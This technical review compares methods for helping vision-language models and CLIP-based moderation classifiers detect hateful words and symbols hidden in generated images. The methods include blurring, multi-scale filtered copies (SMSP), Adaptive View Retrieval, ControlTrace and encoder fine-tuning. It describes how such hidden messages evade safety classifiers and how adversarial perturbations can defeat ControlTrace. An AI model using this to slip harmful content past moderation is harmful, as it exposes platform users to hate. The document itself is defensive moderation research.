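Histogram equalisation spreads a picture's brightness levels over the full range from black to white. It replaces each level with the share of pixels that are at least as dark, multiplied by 255. Suppose a blurred picture contains only greys between 90 and 130, and the darkest fifth of its pixels form a word. After equalisation, the word occupies levels 0 to 51 and the background occupies the levels above. The blur removes detail that competes with the word, and equalisation then increases the contrast between the word and the background.

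With this transformation, GPT-4o flagged 70% of the hateful images, up from 3%, and Q16 flagged 82%, up from 21%. Existing models can therefore respond to the hidden messages without retraining.

But Qu and colleagues tested the transformation only on hateful images, so they didn't measure false alarms. Blurring and equalising produce stark, blotchy pictures unlike most photographs, and Q16 may flag many of them whatever they contain. If it also flagged 60% of harmless pictures after the transformation, its balanced accuracy would be (82 + 40) / 2 = 61%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

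The choice of images also favours blurring. The annotators used blurred and shrunken copies to decide which of the fainter images to keep, so the benchmark leaves out faint messages that blurring and shrinking don't reveal.

A single blur strength also fails on smaller messages. Tu and colleagues applied the same combination of blur and equalisation to their character pictures. Qwen3-VL 8B's score on large characters in realistic scenes rose from 2.4% to 41.8%, but its score on small characters fell from 48.7% to 1.4% in noise, and from 97.1% to 10.0% even in plain black on white.

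### Several copies at once

SMSP, the method Tu and colleagues propose, avoids having to choose one strength. It gives the model the original picture and three processed copies, each suited to a different size of character. To make a copy from a picture of height *H* and width *W*, the software

1. computes the Fourier transform of the picture,
2. removes every wave whose frequency exceeds $\lambda\cdot\min(H/2,W/2)$ cycles per image,
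3. converts the remaining waves back into a picture,
4. shrinks the result by a factor *s*, and
5. pastes it in the centre of a white canvas as large as the original picture.

The canvas matters because it keeps the character small if software later resizes the input.

Both settings increase from the strongest copy to the mildest in equal ratios. For copy *i* of *K*,

$$\lambda_i=\lambda_1\left(\frac{\lambda_K}{\lambda_1}\right)^{\frac{i-1}{K-1}},\qquad s_i=s_1\left(\frac{s_K}{s_1}\right)^{\frac{i-1}{K-1}}.$$

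Tu and colleagues tested the largest and smallest characters to choose the end points, which are $\lambda_1=0.012$ and $s_1=0.1$ for the strongest copy and $\lambda_3=0.05$ and $s_3=0.4$ for the mildest. The middle copy then has $\lambda_2=\sqrt{0.012\times0.05}\approx0.0245$ and $s_2=\sqrt{0.1\times0.4}=0.2$. For a picture 1,000 pixels on a side, the cut-offs are 500 times the values of λ, or about 6, 12 and 25 cycles per image.

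The next table works out what each copy does to a letter E of a suitable size.

| Copy | Highest frequency kept | Width after shrinking | Height of the E, before → after | Frequency of its bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 6 cycles | 100 pixels | 600 → 60 pixels | 4.2 cycles |
| Middle | 12 cycles | 200 pixels | 300 → 60 pixels | 8.3 cycles |
| Mildest | 25 cycles | 400 pixels | 150 → 60 pixels | 16.7 cycles |

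In each case, the filter keeps the bars of the letter and removes most finer texture. Letters of very different sizes also end up equally tall in one of the copies. In Qwen3-VL 8B, a 600-pixel letter covers about 18 tokens from top to bottom, but about two in the strongest copy.

SMSP raised Qwen3-VL 8B's score on all the hidden characters from 13.0% to 84.0%. Every other model improved too. The table gives the percentage of characters each model read in realistic scenes.

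| Model | Original only | With SMSP |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL 235B | 4.4 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 3.8 | 77.2 |
| GLM-4.5V | 4.9 | 69.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2 | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 50.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 41.9 |

The commercial models gained less than the open ones, although both groups scored similarly on the original images. Tu and colleagues describe their settings as robust across models, but they compared only nearby values on three models. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had the two lowest scores on realistic scenes with each of two simpler filters, so they may be weaker at reading blurred characters in general.

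Tests on Qwen3-VL 8B show why one altered copy isn't enough. The table gives the model's overall accuracy on characters hidden in noise and in realistic scenes. In every row, the model also received the original picture.

| Processed copies | Large | Medium | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 77.2 | 92.1 | 92.0 |
| Strongest only | 76.1 | 65.4 | 47.0 |
| Middle only | 54.3 | 90.5 | 74.7 |
| Mildest only | 15.1 | 87.2 | 88.0 |
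| All three, shrunk but not filtered | 31.8 | 84.3 | 87.9 |

Nearly all of the success with large characters, which most closely match a message that fills the picture, comes from the most strongly filtered copy. Shrinking the image without filtering makes fewer than a third of these characters readable, so the filter is essential at that size.

The original picture is essential for everything else. With SMSP, Qwen3-VL 8B did about as well as before on three sets of ordinary questions about pictures, scoring 68.0% on one of them, MMStar, compared with 71.0% without SMSP. When the researchers left out the original, its MMStar score fell to 25.5%, about what guessing would give, and its score on SimpleVQA, a set of factual questions, fell from 46.5% to 5.0%. The fixed filters caused similar losses. A moderation system that replaced each picture with a blurred copy would lose much of its ability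 to detect visible weapons, gore or ordinary text.

The extra copies take time and computing power. Tu and colleagues report that three copies raise the input from 1,023 tokens to 2,949 and the running time from 1.08 to 1.43 seconds. But 2,949 tokens is the input for three pictures, and SMSP as described uses four, which would take 3,912 tokens. They report a running time of 1.77 seconds for that many tokens.

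SMSP also helps with hateful content, though unevenly. On a sample of hidden hateful patterns, Qwen3-VL 8B's score rose from 4.3% to 71.0%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 70.2% with SMSP, but GPT-5.2 reached only 27.0%. The prompt in the main tests stated that the picture contained a hidden character. An operator doesn't know this in advance, and the paper doesn't measure how often the models report hidden characters in pictures that have none.

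### Learning which view to trust

Chen and Soydaner's method, Adaptive View Retrieval, learns how much weight to give each processed copy. It was designed for moderation and tested on harmless pictures as well as hateful ones. The software makes seven views of each picture:

- the original,
- a slightly blurred copy with equalised brightness,
- an edge map with small gaps between edges closed,
- a black-and-white mask that separates likely foreground from background,
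- the same mask with black and white swapped,
- the original colours inside the mask, on a neutral background, and
- a heavily blurred greyscale copy.

The system also has a library of templates, which are plain pictures of known hateful messages and harmless digits. It makes the same seven views of every template, so it can compare a blurred picture with a blurred template and the picture's edge map with the template's edge map.

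A frozen CLIP ViT-B/32 embeds each view, and a small trained network adjusts the embedding. Let $z_x^{(k)}$ be the result for view *k* of picture *x*, and $z_j^{(k)}$ the result for the same view of template *j*. Another trained component, the gate, looks at all seven views of the picture and assigns them weights $\alpha_k(x)$ that add up to one. The score of template *j* is

$$S_j(x)=\tau\sum_{k=1}^{7}\alpha_k(x)\,\langle z_x^{(k)},z_j^{(k)}\rangle,$$

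where the angle brackets stand for cosine similarity and τ is a learned scale. The template with the highest score is the system's best guess at the hidden message.

A separate network, the calibration head, decides whether the picture is harmful. It receives the weighted average of the picture's own embeddings, $\bar z(x)=\sum_k\alpha_k(x)z_x^{(k)}$, but not the chosen template. A new template therefore lets the system name a new message, but the calibration head does not use it to decide whether the picture is harmful. This weakens Chen and Soydaner's claim that an operator can add new threats as templates without retraining the system.

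The full system reached a balanced accuracy of 93.2% on the hateful images from Qu and colleagues and the matching pictures with hidden digits. The table compares it with simpler versions.

| Version | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Full system | 93.2 |
| Seven views, equal weights | 89.1 |
| Seven views available, all weight on the original | 82.6 |
| Original view only | 79.5 |
| Best fixed filter, no training | about 60 |
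| Full system trained only to match templates | 47.8 |

The poor result for fixed filters supports the concern about false alarms in the experiment by Qu and colleagues, where several filters helped reveal hateful messages but also led to more mistakes on harmless digits. The comparison isn't direct, because the fixed-filter baselines don't use GPT-4o or Q16 to judge the filtered pictures.

Training contributes more than the table's top row suggests. A trained system using only the original view and frozen CLIP embeddings scores 79.5%, which is further evidence that the embeddings contain some trace of the hidden message. Adding the other views with equal weights raises the score by another 10 points. The gate adds 4.1, but the full system's score varied by about 3 points between training runs, so the gate's benefit is less certain.

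The gate's weights follow a sensible pattern. For hidden slurs, it relies mostly on the heavily blurred view. For clearly visible symbols, it gives more weight to the views that separate foreground from background, and it shifts towards the blurred view as the symbols become fainter.

The system made 58 mistakes on 1,170 test pictures, missing 41 hateful messages and wrongly flagging 17 digits. Most of the missed messages were symbols, especially faint ones. In one example, the software couldn't separate the symbol from a cluttered scene. The gate gave most of the weight to the blurred view, and the closest template was a digit.

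The error rates imply that only about 180 of the 1,170 pictures were harmless. That total is far more than the 15% of the dataset set aside for testing, so it probably combines three training runs with about 60 harmless pictures each. All the harmless pictures contained hidden digits. The system may therefore have learned to distinguish digits from everything else, and the test can't show how it would treat a harmless hidden word like OBEY or an ordinary photograph.

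The test messages were absent from training, but the benchmark's 39 symbol pictures show only 18 kinds of symbol, so the system could have been trained on one version of a symbol and tested on another. Chen and Soydaner acknowledge that performance drops on unseen families of symbols and that the method isn't designed to discover unknown messages. A platform would need to keep collecting examples as users adopt new symbols.

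### Seven chances to be right

Chen and Soydaner also tested the seven views on HC-Bench with a VLM, Qwen2-VL 2B, without the templates or the gate. The model answered a question about each view separately, and its score rose from 17.0% on the original pictures to 98.2%. But the model got credit if it was right about any of the seven views, while it had only one chance with the original.

If a model had a 40% chance of being right on each of seven views, independently of the others, it would be right at least once in $1-0.6^7\approx97\%$ of cases. A moderation system would still need a way to choose between the answers when they differed.

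Liu and colleagues measured how much accuracy is lost in making that decision. For 45.1% of the outlines in FreqBlind, at least one of the seven answers from Qwen2.5-VL 7B was right. When the most common answer was taken as final, the score dropped to 19.4%. Liu and colleagues had to choose many of the filter settings themselves because the original paper doesn't report them, so better settings might produce higher scores.

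Chen and Soydaner adapted their system to the three *Illusory VQA* sets, this time fine-tuning CLIP as well. It outscored humans on clothes (85.5% compared with 74.6%) and animals (97.6% compared with 93.0%). On digits it scored 96.0% and humans scored 96.69%, which is effectively a tie because the human score comes from samples of about 120 pictures. Their statement that the system exceeded human performance on all three sets is therefore incorrect for digits.

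### Recovering the hidden outline

ControlTrace, which Liu and colleagues introduced in September 2026, learns its own transformation. Because an outline guides the image generator, a network can learn to recover the outline from the finished picture. The researchers trained a small network with 8.4 million parameters on 9,600 pairs of pictures and outlines. A VLM then receives the recovered outline instead of the picture.

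The network's training loss compares the recovered outline *r* with the true outline *t*. If $r_i$ and $t_i$ are the brightness of pixel *i* in each, the main part of the loss is

$$\bigl(1-\cos(r,t)\bigr)+\operatorname{mean}_i\,|r_i-t_i|.$$

The cosine term penalises differences in the overall pattern, and the second term is the average error in brightness. Two other terms reward accurate edges.

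Liu and colleagues compared ControlTrace with their own versions of the earlier methods, using Qwen2.5-VL 7B throughout. The first two columns of numbers give the percentage of hidden outlines and strings that the model identified in FreqBlind. The third gives the percentage of 10,000 ordinary photographs in which it reported a hidden animal or object.

| Method | Outlines | Strings | False reports | Time per picture |
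|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original picture | 6.3 | 2.6 | – | 139 ms |
| SemVink, 40 pixels wide | 19.4 | 53.6 | 10.5 | 84 ms |
| SMSP | 33.3 | 63.4 | 9.0 | 374 ms |
| Seven views, most common answer | 19.4 | 23.0 | 1.5 | 1,126 ms |
| ControlTrace | 60.2 | 61.6 | 5.3 | 146 ms |

ControlTrace is clearly better than SMSP at outlines, especially faint ones. It led to correct answers for 45.4% of outlines at the weakest level, compared with 12.7% for SMSP. The two methods are about equal on strings overall, but SMSP does better when the pattern is strong.

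The comparison may understate SMSP's performance on outlines. For a 512-pixel picture, Tu and colleagues' formula gives shrunken copies about 51, 102 and 205 pixels wide. Liu and colleagues made them 100, 200 and 400 pixels wide and set the frequency cut-offs about twice as high. They also chose ControlTrace's training set-up partly by its FreqBlind scores, which gives ControlTrace an advantage.

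ControlTrace's accuracy also depends on how the picture was made. On pictures from one generator with a different guidance component, it identified 4.8% of the outlines, while SMSP identified 22.6%. Blurring requires no information about how a picture was made, so the simpler methods may be a safer choice for images from unfamiliar generators.

Adding a trained network also creates a new target for adversarial perturbations. JPEG compression, noise and shrinking changed ControlTrace's accuracy on faint outlines by at most 2 points. But a perturbation of at most 4/255, made with full knowledge of the network, reduced that accuracy from 43.3% to 20.3%, and one of 8/255 reduced it to 9.0%. An attacker could therefore combine a hidden message, which gets past the original encoder, with a perturbation that stops the network from recovering it.

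These methods all read letters less reliably than their scores on real words suggest. When Liu and colleagues replaced hidden words with anagrams in the same font, accuracy fell by 23 points with SMSP and 32 with ControlTrace. The VLM probably infers familiar words from the letters it recognizes. Coded spellings and new slang, which are common in online hate, may therefore be harder to catch than dictionary words.

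### False alarms on a large platform

The false reports in the table come from a prompt that allowed the answer "none", though it also stated that the picture contained a hidden pattern. Allowing "none" made the models miss more real patterns. On faint outlines, SMSP's score fell from 12.7% to 3.9% and ControlTrace's from 45.4% to 36.3%. With SMSP and this prompt, the model reported hidden content in ordinary photographs more often than it correctly identified a faint outline.

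A false report doesn't always lead to a false alarm. If a model reports a dog hidden in a holiday photograph, a moderation system looking for hate symbols can ignore it. False reports matter more when the system checks only whether a picture is harmful, because the result doesn't show what the model detected.

Even a low rate of false alarms becomes a problem when hidden hate is rare. If a share *p* of all pictures contain it, and a system flags a share *r* of those and a share *a* of the others, the share of its flags that are correct is

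$$\frac{rp}{rp+a(1-p)}.$$

Adaptive View Retrieval caught 95.9% of hateful images and wrongly flagged 9.4% of harmless digits. If one picture in 10,000 hid a hateful message, a platform that checked a million pictures at those rates would catch 96 of the 100 hateful ones and wrongly flag about 94,000 others, so only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. For half the flags to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to be about one in 10,000. The rate on ordinary photographs could be much lower than 9.4%, but Chen and Soydaner didn't measure it, and a few hundred harmless pictures would be too few to confirm a rate of one in 10,000.

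These methods also add processing time. On the hardware Liu and colleagues used, checking a million pictures with SMSP would take about 65 more hours of processing than checking the originals alone. Asking a VLM about seven views would add about 274 hours, and ControlTrace would add about two. The CLIP version of Adaptive View Retrieval should need much less computation than questioning a VLM seven times, since it only runs a small encoder on each view and can store the template embeddings in advance.

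A platform could reduce both problems by using a fast detector to select suspicious pictures and a slower model to read them. It would act only if the slower model named a specific slur or symbol, and a person could check the answer against the blurred copy. Any message the detector missed would still get through, so the platform would have to set the detector's threshold low and measure the false alarms on its own pictures.

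## Changing the encoder's training and architecture

An operator who controls the encoder can retrain it instead of changing the picture with filters or recovered outlines. Researchers trained a VLM on only 1,500 pictures, and it went from reading almost none of the hidden words in a test to reading nearly 90% of them. But the training and test pictures usually contained the same kinds of message, so a retrained encoder is much less certain to notice a new slur or symbol.

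### Fine-tuning CLIP to flag hidden hate

Qu and colleagues trained several CLIP classifiers on images with hidden patterns. They combined their 1,571 hateful images with about 1,500 that hide something harmless, such as a digit, an apple or a chair, either as a shape or as a written word. They trained on 80% of the images and tested on the rest.

The paper tests two ways of classifying pictures from CLIP's embedding, a linear probe and a pair of learned prompts like Q16's. Each is trained first with CLIP frozen, then with CLIP's weights trainable. The table gives percentages. The last column is calculated from the paper's precision and recall, which is possible because half of the pictures are harmless.

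| Classifier | CLIP's weights | Accuracy | Hateful images caught | Harmless images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | frozen | 62.2 | 58.3 | 34 |
| Learned prompts | frozen | 63.7 | 41.7 | 14 |
| Linear probe | fine-tuned | 82.3 | 84.7 | 20 |
| Learned prompts | fine-tuned | 93.8 | 94.7 | 7 |

Both classifiers draw a flat boundary through the embedding, so the improvement from fine-tuning must come mostly from changes to the embedding. The 11-point difference between the two fine-tuned versions is harder to explain and may only reflect how well each training run went.

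An appendix to the same paper gives a baseline for Q16 without further training. Q16 flagged 17% of the harmless pictures with hidden digits and 23% of those with hidden hate, a balanced accuracy of about 53%. It was therefore probably responding to the surface scene in most of the hateful pictures it flagged.

The 93.8% figure may depend on messages that the classifier had already seen. The hateful images contain only 62 messages, with about 25 pictures each, and Qu and colleagues don't say whether they kept the training and test messages separate. If they split the pictures at random, a typical test message also appeared in about 20 training pictures, and the classifier could succeed by memorising 62 patterns. Such a classifier would still be useful for detecting a known list of symbols. Qu and colleagues warn that the dataset may be too small for training and could lead to overfitting.

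Chen and Soydaner did separate the messages, and their trained system still reached 79.5% from the original picture alone with CLIP frozen, well above the frozen results in the table. But their trained networks can learn curved boundaries between classes, and their harmless pictures hid only digits, which may be easier to tell from hate than a mixture of shapes and words. Scores from the two studies therefore don't show how much fine-tuning adds.

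Rostamkhani and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP on the three *Illusory VQA* sets, which raised its accuracy to between 84% and 94%. Each set uses the same few classes for training and testing, so these results also measure recognition of known patterns in new pictures.

### Teaching a VLM's encoder to read

A classifier only has to sort pictures into two groups, while a VLM has to work out which word a picture contains. Li and colleagues fine-tuned two VLMs on 1,500 posts from CamHarmTI, 500 of each kind. They froze the language model and changed only the vision encoder, so the models couldn't improve by learning which words tend to complete a harmful phrase. The table shows the percentage of hidden words each model read before and after fine-tuning.

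| Model | Object-formed | Compositional | Luminance-modulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 70.4 → 97.8 | 0.5 → 89.3 | 4.9 → 76.4 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 54.1 → 82.4 | 2.1 → 68.1 | 4.6 → 58.2 |

This result agrees with that of Gao and colleagues, who also succeeded by tuning only the encoder. Two groups using different pictures have now found that a changed encoder can supply the words in a form that an unchanged language model can use.

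Fine-tuning improved LLaVA's reading more than its ability to identify harmful posts. After fine-tuning, LLaVA read 68.1% of the compositional words but classified only 56.0% of the posts containing them as harmful. Qwen classified 87.6% as harmful, close to the share of words it read.

The exact scores are uncertain because the test sets were small. LLaVA's percentages after tuning are consistent with a set of 91 posts of each kind, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points on its compositional score. Its earlier scores are consistent with a set of 194, so the "before" and "after" figures probably come from different posts. These uncertainties are far too small to explain a rise of 66 points.

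More seriously, Li and colleagues don't say whether the test words also appeared in training. The encoder may have learned to read letters formed by a scene, or only the overall look of a limited set of words such as "die". They also report no test on pictures without a hidden word, so the tuned models might find words in ordinary scenes that contain none.

After fine-tuning, both models scored about as well as before on MM-Vet, a test of general ability that asks varied questions about pictures. That is reassuring for a chatbot, but a moderation system would also need testing on weapons, gore and ordinary hateful text, because fine-tuning could weaken one of those abilities without lowering a general score much.

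Adding three solved examples to the prompt did not substitute for training. Qwen2.5-VL 72B's reading of compositional text barely changed, and the share of posts containing such text that it judged harmful fell from 11.3% to 2.6%. The examples seem to have raised the model's threshold for calling a post harmful without helping it recognize the word.

### Which layers need to change

Li and colleagues then divided Qwen's encoder into early, middle and late layers and tuned one part at a time. Tuning the early layers worked nearly as well as tuning the whole encoder on compositional and luminance-modulated text, and much better than tuning the middle or late layers. For object-formed words, the choice of layers made little difference. They report the same pattern for LLaVA in their supplement.

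They conclude that the failure comes mainly from the early layers. Their attention maps are consistent with this, since the early layers of the tuned encoders responded to wider areas of the picture. But changing an early layer alters the input of every later layer, while a late layer can only use the information that earlier layers pass on. Tuning the early layers therefore has an advantage wherever the original fault lies.

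The finding also seems to conflict with the anagram experiments, where encoders combined distant parts mainly in their middle layers. The two results could both be explained if the tuned early layers act like a learned blur, reducing the detail of coats and pavement so that the middle layers can assemble the letters with an ability they already had. Blurring the input helps unchanged encoders for much the same reason. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but researchers could measure how much fine detail the early layers pass on before and after tuning.

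If it is right, the choice of training target could matter as much as the choice of layers. An experiment by Liu and colleagues gives some support for this. They trained ControlTrace, the small network that recovers hidden outlines, on the same pictures with two different targets. A VLM identified 45.4% of the faintest test outlines from the network's output when the network was trained to produce the hidden outline, and 13.3% when it was trained to produce a version of the scene with a stronger pattern.

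Replacing the network with a different design of similar size lowered the score by only 3.7 points across all outlines. The same outlines could serve as an extra target when fine-tuning a CLIP-style encoder, though no one appears to have published an attempt.

### Imitating the growth of human vision

Fine-tuning on hidden-pattern images teaches an encoder one task. A more general approach would change what the encoder learns from ordinary pictures, so that it relies more on large shapes from the start. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision* (Lu, Thorat and colleagues, 2025) bases this approach on infant vision, which at first is blurred and has little contrast or colour.

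Lu and colleagues' method alters the training pictures according to a simulated age. Each pass through the training data, or epoch, represents a fixed number of months. In the balanced version, an epoch represents two months, so 150 epochs cover the time from birth to age 25. They collected measurements of human vision at different ages and used them to set three changes to each picture.

The first is blur. If *x* is visual acuity, written as a fraction in which 20/20 is normal adult vision, the standard deviation of the blur for a picture *w* pixels wide is

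$$\sigma=\frac{4\cdot(20/600)\cdot w}{100\,x}.$$

For a 224-pixel image, the blur's standard deviation σ is about 9 pixels at an acuity of 20/600 and 0.3 pixels at 20/20. At 20/600, a sine wave with 4 cycles across the image keeps about 60% of its contrast and one with 10 cycles keeps 4%, so the network must start by learning from very large shapes.

The second change removes weak waves, whatever their frequency. The software computes the picture's Fourier transform and deletes every wave whose power is below a threshold that depends on the age *t* in months:

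$$T_t=\frac{P_{\max}\,\beta\,(1-C_t)}{\max(t/\lambda,\,1)}.$$

$P_{\max}$ is the power of the strongest wave, and $C_t$ is human contrast sensitivity at that age on a scale from 0 to 1. The constant β sets the threshold at birth, and λ controls how fast it falls. With β = 0.0001, one of the values tested, a newborn's picture loses every wave with less than a ten-thousandth of the strongest wave's power.

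The third change fades the colours. If $S_t$ is colour sensitivity at age *t*, also from 0 to 1, the picture becomes a mixture of its greyscale and full-colour versions:

$$I_t=(1-S_t)\,I_{\text{grey}}+S_t\,I_{\text{colour}}.$$

After training, Lu and colleagues tested the networks on sharp, full-colour pictures, including those in IllusionBench, the benchmark of objects formed by scenes. The table shows how often several models identified the hidden shape.

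| Model | Hidden shape recognised (%) |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard training | 8.7 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.5 |
| ResNet-50, stylised training | 14.3 |
| GPT-4o | 15.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 15.5 |
| ViT-L | 17.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 21.2 |
| ResNet-50, developmental training | 36.2 |

The developmental network named the scene in 20.1% of pictures, while most other models did so in about 60%. It learned from ImageNet photographs, not hidden-pattern images, so it can't have memorised the hidden shapes as patterns in scenes. Its 36.2% score is therefore better evidence of general improvement than a much higher score after fine-tuning on the same benchmark.

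A moderation system needs to recognize both the shape and the scene, but the model still missed nearly two thirds of the shapes, and part of its improvement on shapes came from recognizing fewer scenes. Assuming it gave one answer per picture, it named neither the shape nor the scene in about 44% of them.

The network in the table is the version that Lu and colleagues tuned most strongly towards shape. A milder version recognised only 16.4% of the hidden shapes. On ordinary pictures from ecoset, a large collection of everyday objects, the mild settings raised accuracy from 63.0% to 65.0%, while the balanced settings lowered it by about 4 points. So the settings that best preserved ordinary recognition lost much of the improvement on hidden shapes.

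### Why contrast mattered more than blur

Lu and colleagues trained further networks with only some of the three changes and compared their shape bias. It was 0.34 with standard training, 0.41 with only the blur, 0.73 with only the removal of weak waves, and 0.85 with all three changes. Networks that saw the simulated ages in random order had a lower shape bias than those that saw them in order.

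Their explanation is that strong coarse waves carry an object's overall form, while weak ones mostly describe uneven surfaces. This is plausible, but a faint hidden message can also consist of weak coarse waves. A network trained to rely on strong waves might therefore do well on the bold shapes in IllusionBench and overlook a faint slur. The study doesn't report results by pattern strength, and it tested objects rather than words.

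Developmental training also made networks more robust to adversarial perturbations. At the strongest setting of one standard attack, the balanced version kept 39% accuracy, compared with 11% for standard training. So making a network resistant to small changes doesn't always make it worse at detecting large ones, although it did in the experiments on handwritten digits.

The method worked with eight other network designs, including vision transformers, and with two forms of training that use no labels. Lu and colleagues didn't apply it to training on captions, so it is unknown whether a CLIP-style encoder would benefit. Captions might make such an encoder focus on the scene again once the pictures become sharp.

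### Why stylised training falls short

Stylised training also aims to make networks rely on shape. It raises their shape bias, but Doshi and colleagues found that it did little to improve their Configural Shape Score. Results on hidden shapes are only slightly better, with the stylised ResNet-50 recognising 14.3% of the shapes in IllusionBench, up from 8.7% with standard training. When Lu and colleagues mapped the networks' internal vectors for the pictures, the stylised network's vectors still clustered by scene, while the developmental networks' vectors clustered by hidden shape. In the fogged-mirror test by Vadaei and colleagues, stylised training did worse than standard training.

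A likely reason is that repainting a picture in another style destroys its texture but keeps short contours, which are often enough to identify the object. Developmental training removes many of those contours early on, so the encoder has only the large form to learn from at that stage.

### Adding a second encoder or more training losses

Another option is to keep CLIP and add a second encoder. In *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), Shengbang Tong and colleagues gave a VLM features from both CLIP and DINOv2. Alternating the two encoders' tokens helped the model distinguish photographs that CLIP confuses, without making it worse at following instructions. They didn't test hidden-pattern images.

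In the fogged-mirror results, DINOv2 did no better than CLIP with standard labels, but probes trained on the composites recovered more from DINOv2's output than from CLIP's. This suggests that the second encoder would add useful information, but the language model would probably need training on hidden patterns to use it. Alternating the two encoders' tokens also doubles the token count if both use the same grid.

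SigLIP 2 combines some of the same ideas in one encoder. Besides matching pictures with captions, it learns to generate captions, predict the features of masked patches, and match its output for part of a picture to its output for the whole. Doshi and colleagues think that training similar to this last task teaches an encoder to connect local views with the whole.

SigLIP 2 was the best of the frozen encoders on the fogged mirrors, at 23.1%. But Qwen3-VL's encoder started from SigLIP 2, and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL read only 3.8% of the characters hidden in realistic scenes. Better general training evidently isn't enough for a model to read the hidden word in the original picture.

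### Several scales inside the encoder

A multi-scale encoder processes a picture at several sizes and combines the results. Many existing designs add enlarged tiles to help with small print. To detect hidden words that fill the frame, they should add smaller copies of the picture instead.

Adding smaller copies of the image would also take little compute. A 224-pixel image yields 256 patches, each 14 pixels wide. Copies 112 and 56 pixels wide would add 64 and 16 patches, or 31% in total. In the smallest copy, each letter of OBEY would be one patch wide. The encoder would need training at these sizes, because a standard CLIP model learns position embeddings for a single grid.

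The evidence for this is indirect. SMSP and Adaptive View Retrieval show that several copies help when the software makes them before encoding, and SMSP's results suggest that the coarse copies would need filtering as well as shrinking. No published work appears to test an encoder trained to do this internally on hidden-pattern images.

### Feedback and contour grouping

Recurrent networks might help with letters whose edges pass through several objects in the scene. Their neighbouring units exchange signals over several steps, so a response can spread along a contour. In 2018, Drew Linsley and colleagues tested this by having networks judge whether two dots lay on the same dashed curve. A small recurrent network matched or beat much deeper conventional ones.

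Those curves appeared among other dashes, not recognisable coats and faces, and the task didn't include hidden-pattern images. In such images, a recurrent network might follow the outline of the coat instead of the letter, because both are real contours.

Recurrence may not be essential either. In 2025, Ben Lonnqvist and colleagues tested people and more than 1,000 models on objects broken into short fragments. Most models performed barely above chance, but models trained on billions of pictures began to approach human accuracy. This suggests that models can learn to group contours from more data, without a new architecture, although the fragments in this study were also on plain backgrounds.

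### Using an image generator as a classifier

A generative classifier asks which description best helps an image generator to reconstruct the picture. The software adds noise to the picture *x*, has the generator restore it with each candidate description *y*, and chooses the description with the smallest average error:

$$\hat y=\arg\min_y\ \mathbb{E}_{t}\left[\lVert x-\hat x(x_t,y)\rVert^2\right].$$

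$x_t$ is the picture with noise of strength $t$, and $\hat x$ is the restored version. Noise hides fine detail before coarse structure, so the generator has to rely on large shapes. In 2023, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Robert Geirhos found that a classifier built from the generator Imagen classified images by shape rather than texture 99% of the time, slightly more often than people do.

Even a classifier that strongly prefers shape might miss a hidden word. Its generator has learned to connect pictures with descriptions, and most descriptions of a street scene mention the street. "People on a wet street" might therefore fit the pixels of the OBEY picture better than "the word OBEY". The experiments didn't include the hidden-word or hate benchmarks.

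The method is also slow. With 62 candidate messages and 100 noisy copies for each, checking one picture would take 6,200 runs of the generator, so the method could at most serve as a second check on pictures that a faster system had already flagged.

### New kinds of message

To test whether fine-tuning transfers, Tu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL 4B on 2,500 pictures with hidden characters, then evaluated it on the remaining character pictures and on other hidden patterns. The table gives the percentage identified and includes SMSP, their method of adding filtered copies, for comparison.

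| Hidden content | Before training | After training | SMSP, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 11.6 | 22.9 | 77.9 |
| Animals | 33.5 | 31.5 | 92.5 |
| Clothes | 8.5 | 12.0 | 48.0 |
| Handwritten digits | 17.5 | 19.0 | 90.5 |
| Harmful patterns | 1.0 | 1.5 | 25.0 |

Training doubled the score on characters and hardly changed the other scores. Tu and colleagues conclude that additional training alone can't reliably improve perception. The experiment is too weak to support this conclusion, because the model barely learned the original task and so had little to transfer.

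The training method may explain why it learned so little compared with the models in CamHarmTI. Tu and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves a layer's original weights *W* fixed and adds a small correction:

$$W'=W+\frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

Training changes only the narrow matrices *A* and *B*. They set α = 16 and *r* = 64, so the model applied a quarter of the learned correction, and they used a low learning rate. Their characters were also more varied, since most of the individual ones were Chinese. A fair test of transfer would first train the encoder until it reads the familiar patterns well.

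ControlTrace is more encouraging. Liu and colleagues trained it on 2,000 simple pictograms and kept the test patterns and scene descriptions out of its training. It still helped a VLM about as much with four-letter strings as with outlines of objects. A network that learns to recover a pattern without naming it can evidently handle content it hasn't seen.

But ControlTrace did badly on pictures made with a different guidance component. An encoder fine-tuned on one generator's pictures could have the same weakness, and CamHarmTI made its object-formed and compositional pictures with the same tools. A convincing test would leave entire messages, one kind of message and one method of generation out of the training data. None of the fine-tuning studies does all three.

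### The cost of replacing an encoder in use

Fine-tuning on a few thousand pictures takes little computing power. Most of the work is updating software that depends on the old embeddings. If the encoder changes, an operator has to recompute the Stable Diffusion safety checker's stored vectors or retrain Q16's prompts, and set new thresholds.

Platforms that store embeddings to find copies of banned pictures would also have to re-encode their archives. At 1,000 pictures a second, encoding a billion pictures would take about 12 days.

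The language model in a VLM is trained to use the old encoder's output, so changing the encoder can cause a mismatch. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by training the encoder through the frozen language model, so that it learned to produce output the model could already use. A completely different encoder would need a new connecting layer and probably more training of the language model. Changing an encoder can also prevent two models from sharing its output. Llama Guard 4 has the same encoder as Llama 4 Scout, so an operator who changed only the guard's copy could no longer encode a picture once for both.

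Developmental training is more expensive because it requires training the encoder from scratch. CLIP was originally trained with 32 passes through 400 million image-text pairs. To cover 25 simulated years in 32 passes, each pass would have to represent more than nine months, slightly more than the one to eight months that Lu and colleagues tried. This is probably worthwhile only for an organisation already planning to train a new encoder.

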